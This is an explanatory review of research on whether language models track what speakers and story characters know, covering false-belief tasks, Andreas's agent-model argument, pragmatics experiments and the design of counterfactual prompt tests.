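# Whether language models track what speakers and characters know when they continue a prompt

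## What does it mean for a language model to track what a speaker knows?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of documents to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. The documents are full of people who know different things, such as experts and beginners, or eyewitnesses and people who arrived late. What these people say and do depends on what they know, so a good prediction of their next words should depend on it too. Psychologists and computer scientists have been testing whether real models' predictions depend on what the speaker knows and, if so, how the models do this.

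*Language Models as Agent Models* (Jacob Andreas, 2022) gives a small example. A model continues a short passage in which a person named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf together in a vacuum chamber. When the passage describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that Pat predicts the two objects "will fall at the same rate". When the passage says Pat "has never seen this demonstration before", the model writes that Pat predicts the bowling ball will land first. It then adds, without being asked, that this prediction is incorrect because a vacuum chamber has no air resistance, so the ball and the leaf fall at the same rate.

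Andreas wrote the scene and the descriptions of Pat, and the model generated the predictions and the correction after Pat's mistake. Andreas points out that the usual demonstration involves a feather, not a leaf, so a sentence memorised from a physics textbook would not quite have fitted. Andreas takes the pair to show "explicit inference about different beliefs likely to be held by different individuals". That is a strong claim to base on two outputs, one per version, from a single 2022 model, text-davinci-002, which belongs to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that OpenAI has since deprecated the model. The two descriptions of Pat also differ in more than what Pat has seen.

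### Prompts, tokens and probabilities

The text that someone gives a model to continue is the prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Formally, Andreas writes, a language model is just a conditional distribution

p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the next token and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ are all the tokens before it. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Andreas used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. A greedy sample looks the same whether the winning word had a probability of 0.9 or barely beat its nearest rival, and for this reason many researchers skip the generated text and read the probabilities directly. The word "continuation" covers both: the text a model produces after a prompt,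 and the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

With two candidate words, a single number can express the comparison. Suppose a story ends "John looks for the book in the", and the candidates are "box" and "basket". The log-odds are

log p(box) − log p(basket).

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, the ratio is 3. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which makes the log-odds about 1.6. The log-odds are positive when the model favours "box" and negative when it favours "basket". When a word spans several tokens, Trott and colleagues add up the tokens' log-probabilities.

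A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, such as text-davinci-002, is trained further to follow requests. Experimenters can test a base model by giving it an unfinished sentence to complete, and they can also ask an instruction-tuned model a direct question such as "Where will John look?". Trott and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on the instruction-tuned models in their sample.

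Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vector, and the running total for a token is its residual stream. Most of the computation in a layer handles one token at a time, but attention heads move information from one token's residual stream into another's (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next word. In the story about John, the sentence saying that he left the room may come fifty tokens before the blank. For his absence to affect the answer, attention heads have to carry information about it forward.

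### Four things a continuation can reflect

In a fuller version of the story, John puts his book in a box and goes out. While he is away, Mary moves the book to a basket. Mary tells Ann, who saw none of this, that the book is in a drawer. Ann believes her and writes John a letter. The prompt could stop at several places after that, and the best next word would depend on where it stopped.

| What the continuation follows | Next word | A sentence it would suit |
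|---|---|---|
| What is true in the story | basket | "The book is now in the …" |
| What the character John knows | box | "John looks for his book in the …" |
| What Ann, the author of the letter, knows | drawer | "Dear John, your book is in the …" |
| What the model learned in training | shelf | "People usually keep books on a …" |

A model can make a mistake even when it has all the information it needs. If it completes John's sentence with "basket", it has followed the story correctly but used the wrong part of it. "Shelf" would be a different kind of error, in which general associations between words override what the story says. Training matters to every row of the table, because it is also how a model learns whatever it knows about doors, absences and people being unable to see through walls.

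Readers most easily overlook the author's row. In most third-person stories the narrator knows everything, so the narrator's knowledge matches the truth of the story. The two differ in letters, diaries, testimony and dialogue, where the writer or speaker has a limited view. Andreas's claim about models covers both the agent who produced a text and the "other agents mentioned within it". In the second Pat sample, Pat expects the ball to land first, and a better-informed narrator corrects Pat in the next sentence. But the same model could also lose track of a narrator altogether. In another of Andreas's samples, a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood.

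A model may also have to predict what a speaker knows about another character. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* describes a set-up in which a model supplies the child's lines in a conversation between a parent and a child. The parent acts out a story with a puppet, Maxi, whose chocolate is moved while he is at the playground, and asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often get this wrong, so if the child in the conversation is three, a faithful continuation may well be the wrong answer, even though the model can produce the right one.

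The philosopher Aaron Norby and a Harvard co-author propose two requirements for tracking in people: following another agent's understanding of the world, and keeping it separate from one's own. For a language model, this means that John's words and actions must depend on what the text implies about his view, and must not reflect facts he missed. A character's knowledge state here is what the character knows, does not know or wrongly believes, given what the text says the character could perceive or was told.

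### The false-belief task and its true-belief counterpart

The story of the moved book is a version of a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983 to study when children come to understand that another person can be wrong. PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed evolved traits, reproduces their abstract in its *Theory of Mind* entry. Children aged three to nine watched two sketches in which a character put an object in one place and someone moved it to another while the character was away. The children then had to show where the character would look on returning. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

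Forgetting does not explain most of the failures. When children aged four to six answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. Later studies use control questions to check for forgetting. In *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, a child got credit for the answer about the character only after saying correctly where the object was at the beginning and where it was now. The same precaution makes sense for models, because if a model has lost track of the story, its answer about John is little evidence of whether it tracks what he knows.

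Wimmer and Perner also had their character speak, which is more relevant to speakers than his search for the object. The character wanted either to tell a friend truthfully where the object was or to mislead a rival. He wrongly believed it was still in the old place. He would therefore name the old place if he was being honest and the new place if he was lying, so his lie would happen to be true. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also predicted both answers correctly 85% of the time. What a speaker says depends on their aims as well as their knowledge, so a test that uses speech has to make the speaker's aim clear.

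A false-belief story on its own is weak evidence, because a child or a model that always chose the place mentioned first would pass every time. Researchers therefore pair it with a matched true-belief condition, in which the character perceives the change. In *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, a girl named Sarah is present when her father moves her toy, and he tells her to watch. In *Three-year-olds’ theories of mind in actions and words*, the conditions differ only in timing. In the true-belief version, the toy changes boxes before the experimenter leaves the room. She leaves by the side nearest the original box in both versions, so a child who simply went to the door she had used would pass the false-belief condition and fail the true-belief one.

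Trott and colleagues test language models with written stories in which a second character moves an object while the first character is either present or absent. Each story ends in an unfinished sentence about where the first character looks for the object or thinks it is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* scores each answer by the log-odds of the original location against the new one. Log-odds above zero count as correct in the false-belief condition, where the first character was absent, and log-odds of zero or below count as correct in the true-belief condition, where the first character was present. A model that favours the original location in every story gets exactly half the answers right.

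However, accuracy can miss a real effect. A model's log-odds for "box" might be 3 when John misses the move and 1 when he sees it. The model favours "box" both times, so it fails the true-belief item. But the described observation (the part of the prompt that says what John saw or missed) has shifted its probabilities in the right direction. If this happens reliably across many stories, the model is sensitive to the observation, even if it still prefers the wrong answer on true-belief items.

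The false-belief condition also demands more of a model, because it is the only one in which John's belief differs from the facts of the story. When John sees the move, "basket" matches both what he knows and what is true, so a model can answer correctly without telling the two apart. The models in *Developmental Trajectories* were more accurate overall on passages where the character should know where the item is.

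### A represented knowledge state or a learned response to wording

There are two possible explanations for a model getting both versions right. It may represent a knowledge state, meaning that it computes a representation of where John thinks the book is from what the story says he observed, and uses this to predict the next word. Or it may have learned a response to wording. Stories about people who leave and come back are common in text, and a model could learn that the earlier container tends to follow "looks in the" after "while he was away", and that the later one does after "he watched". Those two associations would be enough to pass the pair without any representation of John's view.

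*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the disagreement in this field to a related ambiguity. Some researchers credit a model with theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states, when its answers match people's answers. Others ask whether the model reaches those answers by the same computation people use. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with multiplication, where a lookup table can return the right product of two numbers without carrying out any multiplication procedure. They also imagine an engineer who has heard of the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and reaches for its own head. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes, but it would be a mistake to conclude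 that it recognises itself, or that the test is uninformative about children.

The robot is an easy case because its rule is so crude, and intermediate cases are harder. Critics of infant research have suggested that babies pass some false-belief tests by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A language model might use a similar rule. But to apply it to an unfamiliar story, the model would first have to work out what John last saw, which is already a good part of representing what he knows. The dispute is partly a matter of how wide a range of descriptions the rule covers and how much else about John it governs, such as what he tells Mary or whether the empty box surprises him.

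Still, the two accounts make different predictions. If the model represents John's knowledge, rewording the story without changing what he could see should not change the answer, but adding a few words that let him see the move should reverse it. It should also be possible to find that representation inside the model and alter it. If the model responds to wording, the answer should follow familiar phrases even where they no longer fit what John saw. Hu and colleagues' stricter standard, that the model perform the same computation as people, is more than tracking requires. A model could keep a usable record of what John saw in a form unlike anything in a human mind.

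## Why would a next-word predictor model what a speaker knows?

A base model learns only by predicting text, and nobody tells it separately what a character saw. Andreas argues that this training can still teach a model something about speakers' minds, because what people write depends on what they believe.

### From observations to utterances

The argument starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model of action. An agent's observations shape its beliefs about the world. Its beliefs and desires together shape its intentions, which it acts on. Its actions change the world and lead to new observations, which update its beliefs. When the agent intends to communicate something, its action is an utterance. For example, John left before someone moved his book out of the box, so he believes it is still there. He wants it back, so he tells Ann to look in the box.

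Andreas describes how a collection of texts comes about in the same terms:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D)
I ~ p(I | B, D)
U ~ p(U | I)

A writer comes from a population in which some combinations of beliefs B and desires D are more common than others. The writer forms an intention I that fits them and then produces an utterance U. Only U ends up in the training data. But the start of a text is evidence about its writer's beliefs, and those beliefs are evidence about how the text goes on. If we leave out desires and intentions for simplicity, the best possible prediction is

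p(next word | text so far) = Σ_b p(next word | b, text so far) × p(b | text so far),

where the sum runs over the beliefs b that the writer might hold. Andreas's example is a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but the person writing that sentence probably does, so a good prediction of the next few words depends on what else such a person is likely to think.

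Andreas claims that real models, while predicting words, "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text and of other agents in it. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the model generates next, just as an agent's beliefs affect what the agent says. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a model could carry information about a speaker without using it to make predictions.

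Andreas also roughly defines a belief as a part of an agent's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. By that definition, whatever represents John's belief inside a language model should change when he sees the move in the story.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

To show how this could happen, Andreas built a toy example. An encyclopedia has three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe a set of propositions A, B-type authors believe a different set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary. The articles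 had no author labels.

The trained model's articles were mostly coherent. Of its samples, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, on the network's state at the fifth token of each article. The probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. To test the second claim, Andreas started the network in the average state it had reached on A-type articles. It then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

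It is possible to work out how well a perfect reader would do. Suppose that A and B have no propositions in common and contain m propositions each, and that authors choose each proposition independently and at random. (Andreas specifies only that the sets differ.) An A-type author writes any given A proposition with probability 1/m, an O-type author writes it with probability 1/(2m), and a B-type author never writes it. So if the first n propositions all come from A, the probability that the author is A-type is

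(1/m)ⁿ / [(1/m)ⁿ + (1/(2m))ⁿ] = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ).

The probability that the author draws only on A is 2/3 after one A proposition and 32/33 after five. This inference improves the model's predictions. Before the article starts, the chance that the next proposition will come from A is 1/2. It rises to 5/6 after one A proposition and to 65/66 after five. A model that ignored the author would keep predicting 1/2 and would do worse in training.

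Even a perfect reader will mistake some O-type authors for A-types or B-types, because an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of opening with five propositions from the same set. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the best possible accuracy after five propositions is 1 − 1/48, or about 97.9%. Andreas's probe matched this to the nearest per cent.

The result is impressive, but the task is easier than it would be with real text. To identify the author, a reader only needs to remember whether any A propositions have appeared and whether any B propositions have. Neither the probe nor the steering experiment can therefore distinguish a record of the author's beliefs from a record of the kinds of sentence so far. Nobody in the encyclopedia observes anything, so the example covers how beliefs lead to text but not how observations lead to beliefs.

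Andreas also reviews evidence from models trained on human writing. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without giving it the star ratings. They found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and they could change the tone of generated reviews by fixing its value. In a later study, Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of answers were true with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts supplied the facts needed to answer the questions. Both studies concern a writer's attitude and aims, though, and provide little evidence about whether models track what the writer could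 have seen.

### Speakers who could and could not have known

The Rational Speech Act framework, a family of probabilistic models of conversation, describes how what a speaker says depends on what the speaker has observed. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the example of a speaker who sees pizza crumbs on John's empty plate and says, "John ate some of the pizza." John may have eaten all of it, but the speaker has not looked in the pizza box and so does not know enough to say "all".

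In the framework, a speaker who has made an observation o chooses an utterance u with probability

P(u | o) ∝ exp(α · E[log L₀(s | u) − C(u)]).

L₀(s | u) is the probability that a listener who takes words literally would give to world state s after hearing utterance u. C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α controls how strongly the speaker favours the most useful utterance. E is an average over the states that the speaker thinks possible given the observation o, so the observation affects the choice of words through this average.

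Suppose John ate either part of the pizza or all of it, with equal probability, and the speaker can say only "some" or "all". Set α to 1 and ignore effort. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/2 after hearing it. "All" leaves only one possibility. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| What the speaker saw | Says "some" | Says "all" |
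|---|---|---|
| The box, with slices left in it | 1 | 0 |
| The box, empty | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only the plate | 1 | 0 |

The speaker who saw only the plate never says "all", because the formula gives an infinite penalty to a word that might be false given what the speaker saw. Someone predicting this speaker's words therefore has to consider what the speaker saw as well as how much pizza John ate. If John finished the pizza, a speaker who looked in the box says "all" with probability 2/3, and one who did not look says it with probability 0.

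A listener can infer what happened from a speaker's words, but "some" suggests "not all" only when the speaker could have known whether it was all. If a speaker who looked in the box says "some", the probability that John ate everything falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because a speaker who had seen an empty box would probably have said "all". If the speaker saw only the plate, the probability stays at 1/2.

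A speaker's words are also evidence about what the speaker knows. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker did or did not look in the box. If the speaker says "all", the listener can conclude that the speaker looked, since only someone who looked would say it. Hearing "some" lowers the probability that the speaker looked from 1/2 to 2/5. Scontras and colleagues make the general point that a stronger word such as "all" should make a listener more confident that the speaker is well informed. A language model needs to make this inference when a prompt gives a speaker's words but does not say what the speaker saw.

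### Tests that vary the speaker's access

People consider what a speaker knows when they interpret what she says. Trott, in *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?*, describes a 2013 experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller in which Laura receives three letters, opens one, two or three of them, and reports that "some of the letters have checks inside". When she had opened all three, participants bet that two contained checks. When she had opened only one, they spread their bets fairly evenly over one, two and three.

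Trott gave the same story to GPT-3, and it answered "two" regardless of how many letters Laura had opened. Trott also asked whether Laura knew exactly how many letters contained checks. When the story stopped before Laura's report, GPT-3 correctly answered "yes" only if she had opened all three. When the story included the report, the answer depended heavily on the word she used. GPT-3 answered "yes" in only two of nine versions. Laura said "all" in both, but in one of them she had opened just two letters. So GPT-3 could answer a direct question about what Laura knew, but it did not take this into account when interpreting her report. This result is consistent with Andreas's first claim holding and the second failing. But it comes from only one story, and GPT-3 is now a very old model.

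Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, varied what a speaker could work out. A character sees three open boxes and knows that a fourth, closed box has the same contents as one of them. The character then says that the closed box contains "a blue ball or a yellow ball". This is misleading if every open box contains only yellow balls, because the character must then know that the closed box has no blue ball. Models judged the sentence "good" or "bad", and the researchers compared their judgements with people's. In one set of materials, four of the five best models accounted for at least 90% of the variation in people's acceptance rates. The researchers also tested a finer distinction, whether the sentence is more acceptable when the character is sure of yellow but unsure about blue. Here the five models ranged from 0 to 91%. The models, which include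 GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old.

In the more recent *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which the speaker has either full or partial knowledge. Their main finding was that more thinking weakened the inference from "some" to "not all", or the similar one from "or" to "not both", in 30 of 40 open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen3-8B accepted "not all" in 36% of cases before any thinking and in 1% by the end. A model that almost never draws the inference cannot draw it noticeably less often for a speaker who has seen less, so its answers would not show whether it tracks what the speaker has seen.

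In all of these tests, the model is in the listener's role. None has the model read how many letters Laura opened and then write what she says, which would test more directly whether a described observation changes a continuation.

### Weak points in the argument

The main gap in Andreas's argument is that it doesn't directly explain why a model would track what characters know. The three-step process gives a model a reason to infer the beliefs of whoever wrote the text, but a story's narrator usually knows everything. John's ignorance affects the text only because the narrator keeps track of it and wants John to behave believably. To predict John's words, a model must infer what the narrator thinks John knows, which takes more steps of inference than the encyclopedia or first-person testimony does.

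Another problem is that training text rarely states who saw what. Readers have to infer, for example, that a man in the garden cannot see into the kitchen. The toy model also had no labels, but it had to find only three very different types of author. Andreas notes that learning hidden variables without labels is hard, and that it has often failed in decades of work on inferring grammar from raw text. Andreas suggests that annotating even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

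Some of Andreas's other worries have eased since 2022. Models could then read only a few thousand tokens at a time, and current models can read far more. Andreas also worried that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot carry out long calculations unless it writes down intermediate steps, which reasoning models now do. Andreas's central caveat is that the experiments show "narrow slices useful for specific tasks" rather than general-purpose representations of belief, and that all the experiments are in English.

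Finally, training rewards a correct prediction however the model arrives at it, so tracking John's belief brings no benefit if a learned response to wording predicts the next word equally well. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found that recent models take such shortcuts in a related task. The models had to say whether a speaker had implied something, and in many cases they answered correctly even when the researchers removed the context or the speaker's words, probably because the implied statement was often plausible on its own. Tracking what John knows improves prediction only where the familiar phrases mislead, for instance in a story where he was away but watched the room on his phone. How much a model learns to track therefore depends on how many such passages its training data contain, which can't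 be determined from the argument about prediction alone.

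## How is a counterfactual prompt test designed, and what can its result show?

One description says that Pat is a physicist, and the other says that Pat has never seen the demonstration. Andreas did not specify whether the physicist had seen it before or what the other Pat did for a living, so either Pat's occupation or Pat's familiarity with the demonstration could explain the change in GPT-3's prediction. A counterfactual prompt pair avoids this problem by changing one fact and keeping everything else the same.

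Separating profession from past observation takes four prompts. Pat is either a physicist or an accountant, and has either seen the demonstration before or never seen it. Every prompt ends the same way: someone asks whether the ball and the leaf will land together, and Pat answers "yes" or "no". Here are invented log-odds of "yes" against "no" for an imaginary model, using natural logarithms:

| | Has seen the demonstration | Has never seen it |
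|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Accountant | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The two accountants differ only in whether they have seen the demonstration, and having seen it raises the log-odds by 2.5. For the physicist, it raises them by only 0.4, which makes sense because a physicist can work out the answer from theory. If the words "never seen" simply made "no" more likely, they would lower the physicist's log-odds by about as much as the accountant's. When neither has seen the demonstration, being a physicist rather than an accountant raises the log-odds by 3.6. The comparison closest to Andreas's is between the physicist who has seen the demonstration and the accountant who has not. It gives a difference of 4.0, but because both profession and past observation change, that number alone doesn't show how much comes from what Pat saw.

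Even in this design, the expected answer to three of the four prompts is correct physics, so a model that knows the physics may give it without tracking what the character knows. Only the accountant who has never seen the demonstration should answer incorrectly.

Another check is to apply the edited phrase to somebody else. If Pat's sister is the one who has never seen the demonstration, Pat's answer should barely change. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports a similar check with stories about a moved object. The character who moves the object always knows where it is, so whether the other character was watching should not affect where the mover searches. But OLMo 2 13B, the study's best model, favoured the old location more strongly when the other character had missed the move. Its response to the edit was therefore not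 limited to the character whose view had changed.

### Cues that could produce the same shift

The story of John's book contains many cues besides what John saw. Experimenters control for several of them by counterbalancing, or varying each cue evenly across both conditions. A counterbalanced cue may still affect individual answers, but it cannot explain an average difference between the conditions.

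| Cue | How it could mimic tracking | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | The model favours the location that comes first | Put each location first in half of the stories |
| Most recent mention | The model favours the location that comes last | Put each location last in half of the stories |
| Number of mentions | The model favours the more frequent word | Mention both locations equally often |
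| Only one candidate in the prompt | The model copies it | Include both candidates in every version |
| Words such as "thinks" | The word hints at a mistake | Test "thinks" and "looks for" in both conditions |
| A familiar plot | The model reproduces a known ending | Write new stories with different plots |
| Length | A longer or more heavily edited prompt changes the answer | Match lengths, and compare with an equally large paraphrase |

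Some of these cues have measurable effects. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3's log-odds for the original location were 1.32 higher when the story mentioned that location first. Which location came last made no reliable difference. To mention both locations equally often, they added harmless details, such as a character picking up a sweater from the basket before anyone moves the book.

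Everyday associations can also affect a model's answer. Hu and colleagues point out that a model might predict Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. The fork should therefore start in the kitchen in half of the stories and in the bedroom in the other half.

The word "thinks" can suggest that a belief is wrong, as in "John thinks the book is in the box". Trott and colleagues (2026) found that both people and, on average, the 41 models they tested chose the original location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". If both conditions use "thinks", the word cannot explain the difference between them. But it still raises accuracy on false-belief stories and lowers it on true-belief ones, so neither score alone is a reliable measure of belief tracking.

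Counterbalancing cannot remove the effect of an edit's wording, because changing a fact in a prompt means changing its words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 919 medical exam questions and tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on them. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence. Because the two rates are so close, the first alone is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

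Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens, because larger rewordings change models' outputs more. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one medical question in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. For John's story, a suitable paraphrase would reword the sentence about his absence without letting him see the room. This comparison is needed even when an effect is larger than the random variation between repeated samples from the same prompt. Of the 14 effects that Yang and colleagues found to be larger than that variation, 12 could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing.

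### BigToM and its causal template

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing controlled stories in bulk. The method starts with a causal template in which a person's perceptions affect their beliefs, and their beliefs and desires together lead to actions. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part of the template. In one story, a barista named Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. A further sentence specifies whether Noor sees the swap.

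The researchers combined the sentences into stories, leaving some out depending on what they wanted the model to infer. They made 200 templates with 25 versions of each, or 5,000 test items, and called the collection BigToM. For each item, the model chose between two answers. It had to infer Noor's belief or her next action from what she saw, or her belief from what she did.

In some control versions, a musician starts playing and nobody touches the milk. Noor should still believe that the pitcher contains oat milk, whether or not she notices the musician. A model that had only learned to associate seeing something with a change of belief could get these versions wrong.

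A model got credit for a false-belief story only if it also answered the matching true-belief story correctly. Without this rule, a model that missed the swap could pass the false-belief stories by naming the original milk. Random guessing would get both stories right a quarter of the time.

An early version of GPT-4 got both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story right 97% of the time when inferring beliefs from perception and 79% when predicting actions. For these figures, the stories did not state Noor's original belief and the prompt had no worked example. GPT-4 scored only 40% when inferring beliefs from actions. People also found that task hard, with 82% accuracy on true-belief stories and 72% on false-belief ones. Most of the other models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 65B, did badly at predicting actions based on a false belief. Many also answered according to Noor's original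 belief if the story stated it.

GPT-4 wrote the stories, which may have favored it, so Gandhi and colleagues made another set with Claude 2. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set and beat Claude 2. One limitation remains. The true- and false-belief stories usually state whether Noor sees the swap, so they do not test whether a model can work out from the layout of a room who can see what.

### Measuring the shift

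If LO stands for the log-odds of "box", the book's original location, against "basket", the effect of the described observation is the difference between the two conditions:

shift = LO(John missed the move) − LO(John saw the move).

This should be positive if the model tracks what John saw. The average of the two log-odds is the model's bias, its general preference for one location over the other. Here are three imaginary models, again with invented numbers:

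| Model | John missed the move | John saw the move | Shift | Bias | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1.1 | 2.2 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| B | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 1 of 2 |
| C | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0 | −1.25 | 1 of 2 |

Model A gives "box" three times the probability of "basket" when John missed the move, and one third the probability of "basket" when he saw it. Model B gives "basket" the higher probability both times, but the share of "box" in the two words' combined probability is 38% when John missed the move and 12% when he saw it. Model C gives the same probabilities whether or not John saw the move. B and C have the same accuracy, although only B is sensitive to what John saw. A model answers both versions correctly only if its shift is more than twice the absolute value of its bias.

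Real models can behave as model B does. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and had it decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

A shift in one story could result from details peculiar to that story, so experimenters need to test many stories. Sixteen versions of the same story are not sixteen independent tests, because they share the same characters and objects. Trott and colleagues therefore used a statistical model in both studies that allows the size of the shift to vary from story to story.

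### Scoring words, generating text and asking questions

Scoring two candidate words detects small shifts and works with base models, but it leaves out every other word, even when both candidates are improbable. In the 2022 experiment, Trott and colleagues excluded 17 people who completed the same stories with something other than the two locations, a kind of mistake that two-word scoring would not reveal in a model. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which Yang and colleagues note are unavailable for models such as Claude. It also does not suit models that reason in writing before they answer, because the word right after the prompt is not yet the answer.

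Free generation is closest to ordinary use and can reveal mistakes the experimenter did not anticipate. But with greedy decoding, Model B would write "basket" in both conditions, which would hide its sensitivity. Random sampling would reveal it, but only over many runs.

A direct question such as "Where does John think the book is?" has the drawback that it cues the model to focus on John's view. A model could answer correctly and still write a story in which John walks straight to the basket. But the format made little difference to the accuracy of the 21 instruction-tuned models that Trott and colleagues tested in 2026. The models averaged 62% with questions and 59.4% with unfinished sentences, and the best models did no better with questions.

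### What a shift shows

If two prompts differ only in the sentence about what John saw, and the model gives different probabilities, the edit caused the difference. We can conclude this because the experimenter chose the edit and can rerun the model with everything else unchanged. Controls for wording and word order help narrow down which feature of the edit mattered, but no behavioural test can show which internal variable mediated the effect.

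In an ordinary pair, two things change together: whether John's belief matches the facts, and which word is correct. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, separate them by also swapping the two locations. For John's book, their design gives these correct answers:

| How the book moves | John is away | John watches |
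|---|---|---|
| From the box to the basket | box | basket |
| From the basket to the box | basket | box |

Two cells in the same row differ both in the correct word and in whether John's belief matches the facts. Two cells in the same column differ only in the correct word, and two diagonal cells differ only in whether his belief matches the facts. A model that always answers "box" gets two of the four right.

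Sahin and colleagues also built versions that involve no beliefs. A photograph from before the move still shows the object in its old place, and in the programming language Python, a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes. A model could handle the photograph, the list and John's belief with one general process for detecting that a record is out of date. Its answers about John would then be correct and depend on what he saw, but the process would not be specific to minds. Researchers have to examine a model's internal activations to find out whether it works this way.

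### What it means when nothing changes

A null result is harder to interpret. The model may not track what John sees, or it may be able to but have misread the cue, for instance by not inferring that John could see the basket through a window. It may also, like Model B, have a bias so strong that its preferred word never changes. Or the sample may be too small to reveal a real effect.

Gandhi and colleagues discuss altered stories in which a character could see into a transparent container. Language models had failed on these stories, but GPT-4 made fewer of these mistakes when the researchers added a sentence saying that the character could see through the container. This suggests that GPT-4 had trouble working out what the character could see, rather than what the character would believe after seeing it.

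Simple control questions can help distinguish the possibilities. "Did John see Mary move the book?" tests whether the model understood the cue. Yang and colleagues used a similar check for their gender swaps, asking whether the patient was male, and Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87% of cases. "Where is the book now?" tests whether the model followed the plot. On questions of this kind in *Developmental Trajectories*, OLMo 2 13B did well on where the object was at the start and at the end, and on who moved it. But it could not reliably name the character who first put the object away, even though it tracked that character's beliefs best. Passing one such question therefore does not guarantee that a model has followed the whole scene.

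A null result is much stronger evidence against tracking if the model passes these checks and its log-odds do not shift either. Even then, Yang and colleagues caution that an edit may have an effect even if it changes the model's output no more than a paraphrase does. Paraphrases sometimes change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict.

### Do these tests measure the right thing?

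A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation behind a model's answers, not just the answers. They worry about companies updating a model while researchers are testing it. Each update could work like a new entry in a lookup table, improving the model's scores without changing how it finds the answers. They therefore recommend openly available models that stay fixed, and tests that apply the same principle to an unfamiliar situation.

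Models can also fail harder tests for reasons other than not understanding beliefs. New stories may require a longer memory, rarer vocabulary or more physical reasoning. Hu and colleagues add that written descriptions draw attention to details that would go unnoticed in a real scene. For example, if a story mentions that Sam can't taste what is inside a closed bag, readers may wonder why it includes such an obvious detail, and conclude that she will have to rely on the bag's misleading label.

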